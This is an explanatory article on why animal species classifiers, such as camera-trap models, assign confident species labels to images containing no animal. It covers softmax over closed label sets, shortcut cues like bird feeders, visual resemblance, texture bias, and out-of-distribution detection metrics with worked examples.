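# Why Animal Classifiers Give Species Labels to Images Without Animals: Confounders, Visual Similarity and Missing Classes

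## What a species classifier does and what lies outside its training

A species classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns the name of a species. Ecologists run them on the millions of pictures collected by camera traps, which are unattended outdoor cameras triggered by movement. The nature-recording site iNaturalist uses one to suggest names for what its users photograph. A good classifier is usually right on pictures similar to those it learned from. But many classifiers also return a species name for pictures of a lake, a bird feeder or an empty wood, where any species name is wrong.

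Janelle Shane described an early case on the blog AI Weirdness (2018). Microsoft Azure's photo captioning and tagging service tagged sheep in pictures of green, open country that contained none. Shane zoomed all the way into one picture to make sure, and another had sheep nearby but outside the frame. By Shane's account, the tag appeared with every landscape of this type. Image-recognition programs also mislabelled real sheep in unusual places, calling them cats when they were indoors and dogs when they were on leashes.

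Shane's explanation was that the program had learned from hand-labelled photographs, many of which contained sheep, and had attached the word to "a sort of treeless grassiness" instead of the animal. In *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep*, a reprint of the piece in the magazine Nautilus, Shane says the program labels fur-like texture with a lot of green as sheep, and fur with the shapes of a kitchen as cat. This is a plausible guess based on a handful of pictures, but Shane ran no controlled comparison and did not inspect Azure's training photographs. A shortage of alternatives cannot explain the "sheep" labels, because Azure's service had tags for things other than animals (it also wrongly tagged one of the sheepless pictures "rainbow"). A classifier with only animal classes does have that shortage.

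### From photograph to label

*Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) describes DeepFaune-UK, a current system that sorts camera-trap pictures into 28 classes of British mammals and birds. A separate program, MegaDetector, first draws a box around anything it scores as an animal, a person or a vehicle. Only the animal boxes go on to the classifier. The software cuts out each one with a margin of 20% of its longer side, shrinks it to 182 pixels across and feeds it to a vision transformer, a kind of neural network, which Fergus adapted from a French model called DeepFaune. The transformer produces a list of numbers, called features, that summarise colours, textures and shapes in the crop, though an individual number need not correspond to anything a person would name.

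The last layer of the network turns the features into 28 raw scores called logits, one per class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write this as two functions in a row. If e(x) stands for the features of image x and c for the last layer, then

logits = c(e(x)), and the label is the class with the largest logit.

The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one and keeps their order, so the class with the largest logit is also the most probable. In DeepFaune-UK the last layer is linear. Each class has its own weights, and its logit is the weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A given feature value therefore adds the same amount to the "badger" logit whether a badger or a tree stump produced it.

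The detector is the only step that can turn a picture away. Fergus ran the system on 2,857 frames that human reviewers had marked as empty, and 848 of them came back with an animal label. (Some of those labels may have been fair: at least five of a sample of 48 did show an animal that the reviewers had missed.)

The weights come from training. Fergus took DeepFaune's network, gave it a new last layer of random weights, and trained it on 42,719 crops with known labels. For each crop, the training software computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. In its basic form this is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct class. The penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. At first it adjusts only the last layer, and later it also adjusts the last four of the network's 24 blocks.

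That penalty depends only on p. The animal's fur can raise p, but so can a fence in the background. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) give the example of a network learning to separate waterbirds from landbirds. It receives only images and labels, with no information about what makes a bird a waterbird.

In a toy experiment reported in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position. Shape or the number of white pixels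 (the moons were smaller) would have separated the training pictures equally well, so the training data could not single out the rule a person would have wanted. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, a common design for images, could not have taken this particular shortcut.

iNaturalist gives its own users much the same warning. Its help page, iNaturalist's *Why can't computer vision identify my photo correctly*, explains that the model learns to recognise typical iNaturalist photos of a species and not the species as such. Most of those photos show living things where people found them, so the model will probably do badly on pinned insects.

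Training also does not push a network to learn distinctions that the labels do not require. In an example from Li and colleagues, a network trained only to separate cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog has the features that the network uses to tell trucks from cars. Training never penalised the network for ignoring the other differences between dogs and trucks.

### New content and new conditions

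Training photographs come from particular cameras, seasons and species. Statisticians treat each photograph and its label as a draw from a probability distribution over such pairs. A new photograph is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if from a different one. The closed-world assumption is that every input a model receives in use will be in-distribution. Yang, Zhou and colleagues observe in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) that most machine-learning models rely on this assumption.

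One of the two ways a photograph can depart from the training distribution is a semantic shift, in which its content belongs to none of the trained classes. The French DeepFaune model has no class for the muntjac, a small deer introduced to Britain, so any species label it gives a muntjac is wrong. A picture with no animal in it is also a semantic shift for a model whose classes are all animals.

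In a covariate shift, familiar content appears in new conditions. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that recognition programs found and named cows in alpine pastures but missed cows on a beach or labelled them poorly. The distribution of images, P(x), has changed, but the probability of each label given the image, P(y|x), has not. The classes still include the correct label for a cow on a beach, but they include none for a muntjac or an empty lake.

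Conditions change even at a camera that never moves. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 camera traps, each for at least six months, through changes of season, weather and vegetation. They gave BioCLIP 2, a model that can name more than 800,000 species, the list of species to expect at each camera, so missing classes were not the problem. It was more than 90% accurate at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% accurate at another 162. Some cameras may have photographed species that are harder to identify, so new conditions may not explain all of the variation. On a set of 20 cameras, plain fine-tuning on each camera's earlier pictures cut average accuracy in the following period from 75.8% to 53.2%. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to scarce and imbalanced training data as well as to changes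 in backgrounds and species.

Researchers do not use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) consistently. Most work on detecting OOD images uses the term only for new content. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on one such method, counts familiar classes in new lighting or a new style as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to name them. Fergus uses the term for pictures from a separate citizen-science archive, MammalWeb, although all 14 species in that test are among DeepFaune-UK's classes. The classifier had a macro-F1 (a score averaged over species, with 1 as perfect) of 0.991 on held-out crops from Fergus's own archive, and the full system had 0.778 on MammalWeb. This drop is mostly due to new conditions. Two species with only three pictures each scored zero on MammalWeb, and without them the average there is about 0.91.

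It can also be unclear whether an image shows new content or new conditions. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, imagine showing a cat to a classifier with two classes, dog and vehicle. The cat is new content if the first class means "dog", but the same training could have produced a classifier that separates animals from vehicles, which would make the cat an unusual example of the animal class. Similarly, empty woodland is new content only because the classifier has no class for it. If the training data included enough pictures of empty woodland labelled "empty", it would be in-distribution.

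### Cues, spurious correlations and confounders

Suppose most of the greenfinches in a set of training photographs are sitting on bird feeders. The classifier can then use the feeder as a cue, which is evidence for the species that comes from something other than the animal. The link between feeders and greenfinches is a spurious correlation. It holds in the training photographs, and relying on it will raise the classifier's score on similar ones, but a feeder in another garden does not indicate that a greenfinch is there.

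In the strict sense, a confounder is a common cause that makes the cue and the species appear together. For feeders and greenfinches, it could be the choice to put the camera in a garden, since gardens have feeders and greenfinches visit gardens. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" loosely for the feeder itself. Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping the word for the common cause and calling a cue like the feeder a shortcut.

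In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) similarly divide an image into class features, such as the shape of a beak or the pattern of fur, and features of the surroundings, such as water. A classifier of waterbirds and landbirds can therefore be given two kinds of OOD image. A boat on a lake is a cue-only image, which Ming and colleagues call spurious OOD, because it has the water but no bird. A cat indoors has neither a bird nor the birds' usual surroundings.

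### Measuring rejection with ten images

One remedy is to give each picture a score, such as the probability of the top class, and to accept the label only if the score reaches a threshold. Researchers usually measure how well this works with FPR95 and AUROC. Here are ten invented pictures with their scores.

| Animal present | Score | No animal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.98 | Lake | 0.93 |
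| Badger | 0.95 | Bird feeder | 0.70 |
| Duck | 0.91 | Empty wood | 0.55 |
| Roe deer | 0.84 | Tree stump | 0.41 |
| Hedgehog at night | 0.62 | Blank night frame | 0.30 |

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang et al., 2017) defines it as the chance that an OOD image passes as in-distribution when the threshold lets through 95% of the in-distribution images, so a lower value is better. With five animal pictures, no threshold can let through exactly 95%. The usual fix, which *EulerLoRA* (2026) spells out, is to let through at least 95%. Four out of five would be only 80%, so all five have to pass, and the threshold drops to the hedgehog's 0.62. The lake and the feeder then pass as well, which makes two of the five pictures without animals and an FPR95 of 40%.

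AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes it as the probability that a random positive example, here an animal picture, scores higher than a random negative one, here an empty picture. The table gives 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one animal picture and one empty picture. The fox and the badger each score higher than all five empty pictures, the duck and the deer each score higher than four, and the hedgehog scores higher than three. The animal picture therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

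FPR95 and AUROC can change by quite different amounts, because a few hard animal pictures can determine FPR95. Without the hedgehog picture, the threshold rises to 0.84 and only the lake still passes. FPR95 halves to 20%, while AUROC rises from 0.84 to 0.90.

Some papers also reverse FPR95. *MorphSNN* (2026) defines it as the share of in-distribution images that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the table above, catching all five empty pictures means rejecting every image that scores up to 0.93, the lake's score. That also rejects the duck, the deer and the hedgehog, three of the five animal images, so FPR95 is 60%. AUROC is 0.84 under either definition.

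### Three explanations for the label

A species classifier might label a picture of an empty bird feeder "greenfinch" for several reasons. All its classes may be species, so one of them has to score highest. Something in the picture, such as a yellowing leaf, may have roughly the colour and outline of a greenfinch. Or the feeder itself may lead to the label, because feeders and greenfinches often appeared together in the training photographs.

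These explanations can all be true of one picture. The label is a species because the classifier has no other classes, but that doesn't explain which species the label names. The leaf and the feeder both affect this. The last layer adds up contributions from all the features, so each can supply part of the winning score.

Grass is the obvious explanation for the sheep labels in Shane's landscapes. A pale rock could also have contributed if its features were close to a sheep's, and a person searching every speck for sheep would have passed over it. Fergus's empty frames are also hard to interpret. Once the detector had passed them on, the classifier could give them only animal labels. But it labelled 188 of the 848 frames as cat and 80 as sheep, and the lack of an "empty" class cannot explain why it chose those two labels so often.

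## Why an image with no animal still gets a species label

Take a small classifier with three classes: fox, badger and hedgehog. It produces three logits for every picture, including a picture of an empty wood, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If the logits are z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

A classifier with more classes has more terms in the sum. Suppose the image of the empty wood gets logits of 2.0 for fox, 0.5 for badger and 0.1 for hedgehog. The exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.11, and dividing each by their total gives about 73%, 16% and 11%. An exponential is always positive, so every species gets a share, and the shares add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "no animal".

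Now subtract 5 from every logit, which leaves −3.0, −4.5 and −4.9. All three exponentials shrink by the same factor (about 148), the factor cancels in the fraction, and the probabilities are again 73%, 16% and 11%. This property is called shift invariance. It is easier to see if the top and bottom of the fraction are both divided by exp(z_k):

p_k = 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(z_j − z_k) over all other classes j).

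This version contains only differences between logits. If a high logit means strong evidence for a species, the second set of logits describes a picture with hardly any evidence for any of the three species, but the classifier still labels it "fox, 73%".

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) reports a related effect in "fooling" images, which look nothing like a chosen class but are constructed to score highly for it. Many of these images had very low scores for the other classes. Bendale and Boult suggest that lowering the competing scores is one way to raise the probability of the chosen class.

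The overall level of the logits is still available before the softmax step. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier work separated familiar from new classes better with the largest logit than with the largest probability. But training does not directly tie the overall level to the amount of evidence. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, so it too stays the same when the same number is subtracted from every logit.

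### A probability that assumes an animal

What the softmax output estimates is the probability of each species given the image and given that one of the trained species is present. Enevoldsen and colleagues write the aim of closed-set recognition, in which every input belongs to a known class, in just this form. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, supply the factor that is missing:

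P(fox | image) = P(fox | image, a trained species is present) × P(a trained species is present | image).

The classifier's 73% is the chance of a fox given that one of the three animals is present. If someone looking at the empty wood puts the chance of any of them being there at 2%, the chance of a fox is 0.73 × 0.02, or about 1.5%. The classifier still outputs 73% because it can't learn the chance that an animal is present from an animals-only training set, where every photograph has a species label and that chance is always 1.

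A longer list of classes does not remove the problem. Bendale and Boult examined a network with 1,000 classes, and it labelled a picture of rocks "baseball" and an unfamiliar fish "hammerhead shark". They found that only a small fraction of pictures from unknown classes get probabilities low enough for a threshold to reject them.

A low probability can also come from uncertainty about which label is right, which Li and colleagues distinguish from uncertainty about whether the image is OOD. If a blurred animal is certainly either a fox or a badger, each label should get about 50%. That is lower than the 73% for the empty wood, even though the blurred image contains a trained species.

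### What decides between the species

A linear last layer gives class k the logit

z_k = w_k · e(x) + b_k,

where w_k are the class's weights, e(x) the image's features and b_k the constant, or bias. If an image produced no features at all, the biases alone would choose the species.

To see what values would suit the biases, suppose a classifier has to give the same probabilities for every picture, and 70% of its training pictures show foxes, 20% badgers and 10% hedgehogs. Its average cross-entropy loss is lowest, at about 0.80, when its probabilities match these frequencies. Giving a probability of one third to each species would result in a loss of about 1.10. Biases equal to the logarithms of the frequencies would produce the matching probabilities, even if the same constant were added to every bias.

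Class frequency also affects the label when a picture has features. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a species given an image is proportional to P(image | species) × P(species). If a picture is equally likely to turn up among fox photographs and among hedgehog photographs, fox is seven times as probable as hedgehog because the fox class is seven times as common.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, get the same frequencies by assuming that out-of-distribution (OOD) images are statistically independent of the trained classes. Neither an image's appearance nor the fact that it is OOD then affects the class probabilities, so each class's probability is its share of the training data. Several earlier detection methods had assumed equal shares for all classes.

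Their evidence for this is indirect. They trained a network on a very unbalanced selection from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested it on four sets of OOD images. The GradNorm detection score depends on how far the softmax output is from equal probabilities for every class. Replacing those equal probabilities with the class frequencies in the training data cut its average FPR95 from 80.5% to 70.1%. The same change to a score based on the largest probability only moved FPR95 from 95.4% to 94.5%, close to the 95% that random scores would give. The independence assumption is also doubtful for species classifiers, because a photograph of an empty lake shows the same water as many training photographs of ducks.

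Liu and colleagues examined the labels given to out-of-distribution (OOD) images by networks trained on CIFAR10-LT, a set of small pictures in ten classes where the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest. When the detection threshold was set to catch 95% of the OOD images, the ones it missed tended to have labels from the frequent classes. This result covers only the OOD images that the detector scored as least likely to be OOD, and the networks had also seen other OOD images during training.

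*[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data* (Lee and Lee, 2023) reports a less simple pattern. Lee and Lee trained networks on the same sort of unbalanced data, then gave them 1,000 images of pure noise and 1,000 photographs from classes the networks did not have. The networks labelled every noise image as class 2, 4 or 6, which are bird, deer and frog in the usual numbering. None of these is the most frequent class. The photographs were spread over more classes. Lee and Lee suggest that the noise images get the same few labels because their features are very similar.

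One of the training methods used images from the rare classes more often and replaced some of the repeated images with noise. The resulting network gave rare labels to unfamiliar photographs more often than networks trained with the other methods did. The mix of labels in training therefore seems to affect which labels unfamiliar photographs get, although this method also changed the images.

DeepFaune-UK gave Fergus's empty camera-trap frames several different animal labels, so class frequency cannot fully explain why empty frames get species labels. If it did, the most frequent class would always score highest and every empty frame would get the same label. Differences between the images must therefore have affected which labels the model gave.

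### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

Class frequencies also rarely produce a probability of 99%. A theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows one way a network can produce one that high. The theorem applies to networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

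Suppose we multiply all the pixel values of an image x by a growing number α. Beyond some point the image stays in one region for good, and there

z_k = α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are the weights and constant for class k in that region. The gaps between logits now grow in proportion to α. If there are two classes with logits of 0.3α and 0.1α, the first has a probability of 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50. The theorem says that one class approaches 100% for almost any starting image, as long as no two classes have identical weights in the region. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) has a related result for fully connected ReLU networks trained by gradient descent, whose outputs approach straight lines in every direction from the origin.

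Hein and colleagues note, though, that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. When they tested it on noise images, a network trained on handwritten digits needed a median α of only 1.5 to reach 99.9% confidence, and three networks trained on colour pictures needed between 8 and 28. When they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still got a confidence above 95%.

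Ordinary pictures gave less extreme results. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, gave its top class an average probability of 95% on CIFAR-10 test pictures, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 74% on pictures of classrooms. The last two averages are much too high for pictures that fit none of the classes, since an even split would give each class 10%.

### Why predictions can also become cautious

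In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a tendency in the other direction. As inputs differed more from the training data, the networks' predictions tended to move closer to one constant answer. For a classifier, that answer is a set of probabilities that match the class frequencies in training. They tested networks on eight datasets, with inputs such as noisy photographs and sketches of familiar objects, and measured the difference by how easily a separate model could be trained to tell the test data from the training data.

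Kang and colleagues argue that a network's weights respond mostly to feature patterns that were common in training. The features of an unfamiliar image fit these patterns less well, so the weighted sums shrink from layer to layer and the biases largely determine the output. They checked what a network would output if the signal in one of its last layers were zero, and the result was close to the class frequencies.

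There were exceptions to the drift towards the constant answer. Digits that the researchers had altered to mislead the network produced larger signals than normal digits, and predictions further from the constant answer. A network that estimated age from faces drifted towards the constant answer when the pictures were blurred, but not when they had speckled noise. Instead, it gave higher ages to noisier faces. Kang and colleagues guess that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A species classifier might similarly mistake fur-like texture in an empty picture for fur.

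The formula for the logits explains how both results can hold. Hein and colleagues make the input larger without limit, so the part that depends on the image grows and the biases stop mattering. In most of Kang and colleagues' tests, that part shrinks, leaving the biases. Photographs have limited pixel values, so the second situation is probably more common in practice. But Kang and colleagues studied familiar classes under new conditions. Images like a sketch of a dog still have a correct label, unlike a photograph of an empty wood. An empty frame may also be close to the training data if the same camera supplied training pictures, since it has the same trees and light.

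*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) studies layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size. This rescaling stops the logits from growing without limit as the input grows, as they do in Hein and colleagues' proof. Vision transformers like the one in DeepFaune-UK normally have many of these steps. But a classifier with limited logits can still be very confident, since with two classes a gap of 5 between the logits is enough for 99% confidence.

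Recent measurements suggest that classifiers are often no more uncertain about images outside their trained classes than about images within them. In 2025, Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models, including modern transformers, with several scores based on the logits. The average FPR95 was above 60%, which means that thresholds set to accept 95% of images from the trained classes also accepted, on average, more than 60% of images from outside them. On pictures of striped textures, the models' uncertainty was indistinguishable from their uncertainty on pictures of the trained classes.

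Even a classifier that does become less confident on unfamiliar images has to name a species if species are its only options. Kang and colleagues showed this with a task in which a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining to answer scored 0. They trained one network to predict the points for each option. With ten equally common classes, naming any given class scores an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network that predicts these averages will decline. This network declined more often as the pictures became stranger, while an ordinary classifier, trained only to pick the right class, almost never declined.

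The closed label set explains why a photograph of an empty lake gets a species label, but not why that label is "duck, 93%". A classifier with 28 classes could still name a species while giving each class about 3.6%. For duck to reach 93% while the other 27 classes are tied, its logit has to be about 5.9 higher than each of theirs. Class frequency alone would produce that gap only if 93% of the training photographs showed ducks. Otherwise, most of the gap has to come from what the network detects in the picture.

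## Species labels that come from visual similarity

A picture without an animal can still contain something that looks like part of one. For example, the cords of a string mop look a lot like the coat of a komondor, a Hungarian sheepdog. A person who sees the handle will not mistake the mop for a dog, but a classifier trained only on dog breeds did not need to learn to recognize handles.

Li and colleagues make this argument with a cat-and-dog classifier that is given a picture of an airplane. The classifier may confidently label the airplane a cat or a dog if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, even though it looks nothing like either animal overall.

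Suppose a network classifies pictures as cat or dog, and the cats in its training pictures have more pointed ears than the dogs. Its linear last layer gives a feature for pointed shapes a weight of 1 for cat and −1 for dog, while all other weights and the biases are the same for both classes. Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so only the pointed-shape feature affects them here. A cat whose ears give this feature a value of 2.5 gets a logit gap of 5 and a cat probability of 99.3%. An airplane whose tail fin gives it the same value also gets a cat probability of 99.3%, because the other features that its wings and engines activate don't affect the result. Real networks have hundreds of features, so a single match will seldom decide the label, but features shared with an animal can still raise its probability in the same way.

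Li and colleagues also tested their example of cars, trucks and dogs on CIFAR-10 pictures. LeNet-5, a small, early neural network, labelled dogs as trucks with nearly the same high confidence as it labelled real trucks.

In another experiment, a larger network, ResNet-18, learned to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. In a two-dimensional plot of its features, pictures of dogs lay almost entirely on top of pictures of cats. Each picture was also scored by its Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from its features to the centre of the nearest class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. This score had an AUROC of 0.537 at telling dogs from the trained classes, barely better than chance. Cats were the only animals in training, so the network could have identified them by fur or legs without learning how a cat differs from a dog. But the experiment tested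 images of an unseen animal, not images without animals, and dogs resemble cats much more than a lake or a tree stump does.

A single conspicuous feature can also mislead a classifier with several animal classes. In *OoDAnalyzer*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) examined the mistakes of a network with five classes: cat, dog, rabbit, tiger and wolf. The network labelled some tabby cats as tigers, and maps of the image regions that most affected the label highlighted the cats' black stripes. Most of the cats in the training pictures had plain coats. The network also labelled cartoon cats and dogs with oversized ears as rabbits. Adding 400 tabby cats to the training data raised overall accuracy from 88.2% to 89.1%, a small gain that could partly come from having more pictures of any kind.

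The more a new category resembles one a classifier was trained on, the more likely the classifier is to confuse the two with high confidence. Lang (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*.

### Missing features and new features

A classifier may not treat the mop's handle as evidence against "komondor", although it should. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) suggest why in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*. They studied the common practice of treating an image as unfamiliar if its largest logit is low. They hypothesize that this works mainly because the network detects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

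Many features are positive when a certain pattern is in the image and zero otherwise. An unfamiliar object usually contains fewer of the patterns the network has learned, so there is less to add up and the logits are lower. Patterns the network hasn't learned to detect don't affect the logits. On this account, a photo of a wood with no animals should usually get low logits, but a mop can get a high one for "komondor" because its cords activate familiar features and its handle doesn't lower the logit.

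Dietterich and Guyer first counted active features. They trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. Pictures from the six trained classes had an average of about 10 features with a value above 1, and pictures from the other four had about 6.

They then looked for the features that respond to the object itself. They trained a network on eight classes, including birds, dogs, boats and trains, and made copies of the test pictures with the object strongly blurred and the background still sharp. If blurring lowered a feature's value, that feature depended at least partly on the object.

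Dietterich and Guyer then examined 857 pictures from seven classes that the network did not have, such as cats, cars and sofas. For each picture, they compared each feature's contribution to the largest logit with its contribution in an average picture of that logit's class. In the picture whose largest logit was lowest, the features that normally detect the object and raise its logit contributed 6.2 less than usual. The other object-dependent features together contributed only about 1.3 less.

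Across all 857 pictures, the features that detect the object and raise its logit accounted for nearly all the variation. In the unfamiliar pictures with the highest top logits, these features contributed more than they do in an average picture of the class. This would be expected if resemblance to the trained object causes confident mistakes, but it doesn't prove it, because Dietterich and Guyer identified the features on pictures of trained objects. A feature that responds to a dog's coat in those pictures might respond to the carpet in a picture of a sofa.

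The hypothesis also implies that a network trained to separate more classes should learn more specific features, which fewer unfamiliar objects would activate by accident. When a network was trained on ten classes from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, its largest logit distinguished those classes from ten unseen ones with an AUROC of 0.757. Training on 80 more classes raised the AUROC to 0.886, even though the score still used only the original ten classes' logits.

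In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, Tematelewo (2024) used scores based on the largest logits, along with other signals, on camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti. The classifier had ten animal classes, including zebra, giraffe and topi. The system detected pictures of other animals, such as baboons, cheetahs and warthogs, with an AUROC of 0.83. All of these pictures contained animals, so the result does not measure how well the system would do on empty frames.

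### Where the information is lost

A network might fail to use the mop's handle because it has no feature that responds to handles, or because it has such a feature but the feature does not affect the komondor logit. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that the second problem is important.

Many of a class's last-layer weights are close to zero, since a feature that identifies one class is often irrelevant to another. The handle might activate a feature for long thin legs, which helps identify greyhounds but has almost no weight in the komondor logit. According to Rabinowitz and colleagues' attenuation hypothesis, these small weights help the network separate its classes but also discard information that could show that an image belongs to none of them.

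One example uses a network called Hiera-H and a single ImageNet class, number 389 (in the usual numbering, a fish called the barracouta). Pictures of this class had an average logit of 8.96. The unfamiliar pictures that the network most confidently put in the same class averaged 8.14, so the logit hardly separated the two groups. Their features looked different before the weights were applied.

The COSTARR method compares an image with the average training image of the class the network chose. It compares both the features and the products of each feature and the class's weight for it, then multiplies the resulting similarity by a rescaled logit. In the example, the average COSTARR score was 0.65 for real members of the class and 0.37 for the other images.

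Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested COSTARR on NINCO, a larger set of unfamiliar pictures. Their score is higher when a method labels familiar pictures correctly and rejects unfamiliar ones, and its maximum is 1. On Hiera-H, COSTARR scored 0.812, while using the largest logit scored 0.706. A version of COSTARR that used only the weighted products scored 0.807, even though small weights shrink much of the information in those products. Most of the gain on this network therefore seems to come from checking whether the products form the usual pattern for the class. A logit is only the sum of the products, so it can be high even when their pattern is unusual.

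Results on the older ResNet-50 support the attenuation hypothesis better. On this model, the version with only the weighted products scored 0.365, the one with only the unweighted features scored 0.681, and the full method scored 0.699.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also point out that unfamiliar images do not always produce smaller feature values than familiar ones. Researchers have found smaller values in some networks and larger values in others, so the pattern in Dietterich and Guyer's CIFAR-10 experiment isn't universal.

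Networks can also lack the features needed to tell ImageNet pictures from pictures outside the ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues measured this by training a linear classifier to separate the two kinds by their features. Unlike a normal detection method, the classifier was trained on labelled examples of both, so its errors roughly measure how much the features overlap. The overlap shrank slowly as networks got larger. Even with the largest network, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, the AUROC on difficult pictures stayed below 0.95. Ordinary detection methods did worse than the classifier, so the features also contained useful information that those methods did not use.

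In one test from *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023), rockets were the only normal class and the system had to flag everything else. Airplanes were hard to flag because their features were close to those of rockets. Sivaprasad and Fritz used a type of network whose whole computation for a given image can be written as one set of weights, and they measured how closely those weights matched the image. A poor match suggests that the image contains something the network does not represent. Adding this measure to a familiarity score reduced the number of missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult tests.

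### Fooling images and texture

The best-known examples of confident labels for images that don't contain the labelled object come from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). The paper used a program that randomly changed images and ran them through AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. For each of the 1,000 classes, the program kept the highest-scoring image so far and continued to change it.

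When the program changed individual pixels, the images looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was about 22%, but images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. The median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 rounds when the program instead drew images from formulas that tend to produce symmetry and repetition.

Most people could not guess the labels of these images, but many of the labels make some sense in hindsight. The "baseball", for instance, has red stitching on a white background. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an image needs only the features that distinguish a class from other classes to get its label, even if it lacks most of what a typical member looks like. Similar images also got high scores for similar animals. One type of image scored highly for three kinds of lizard, and another for three kinds of small, fluffy dog.

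Images for the dog and cat classes generally received lower confidence scores, possibly because ImageNet has many breeds. An image that scores highly for one spaniel breed will probably score highly for another, so the softmax function divides the probability between them. For the same reason, a classifier with many similar species might be less confident when it labels a mop.

These images came from a long search for high scores, so we can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary photograph gets a confident wrong label. ImageNet-O, a test set that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2019, has a similar limitation. They used ordinary photographs of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but chose ones that a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence. Other networks may make fewer mistakes on them.

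Texture is one kind of feature that can produce such labels. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture; increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) gave a ResNet-50 a picture of only elephant skin, and the network classified it as "Indian elephant" with 81.4% confidence. They then gave a picture of a cat the texture of elephant skin while keeping the cat's outline. The network's top labels were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri, a kind of lemur (26.4%), and black swan (9.6%). People mostly go by shape in such cases. Cracked mud with a texture similar to elephant skin might plausibly get the same label, even though it isn't part of an elephant.

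This bias depends on the training pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same type of network on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, it learned to rely on shape. Some later models, including the very large vision transformer ViT-22B (2023), also rely on shape much more than the networks of 2018 did. Researchers are still working on the problem for convolutional networks, as in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026). A classifier that relies on shape can still make mistakes based on similarity, since a tree stump can have the outline of a sitting hare.

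### Telling resemblance from a cue

A classifier can label a mop "komondor" because the mop looks like the dog's coat. Labeling a bird feeder "hummingbird" is a different kind of mistake. The feeder looks nothing like the bird, and it can act as a cue only because feeders and hummingbirds appeared together in the training photographs.

A mop's cords would look like a komondor's coat even if no training photograph showed the two together, whereas a classifier connects feeders with hummingbirds only because they appear together in its training data. The two mistakes therefore call for different training data. Photographs of hummingbirds away from feeders should make the classifier rely less on feeders, but photographs of komondors away from mops would do little about the resemblance. The classifier instead needs pictures of mops with their own label, so that it has to learn to tell mops from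 komondors.

The size of the logit does not show which kind of mistake the classifier made. If feeders were common in training, the network learns features that detect feeders just as it learns features that detect feathers, and either can raise the "hummingbird" logit.

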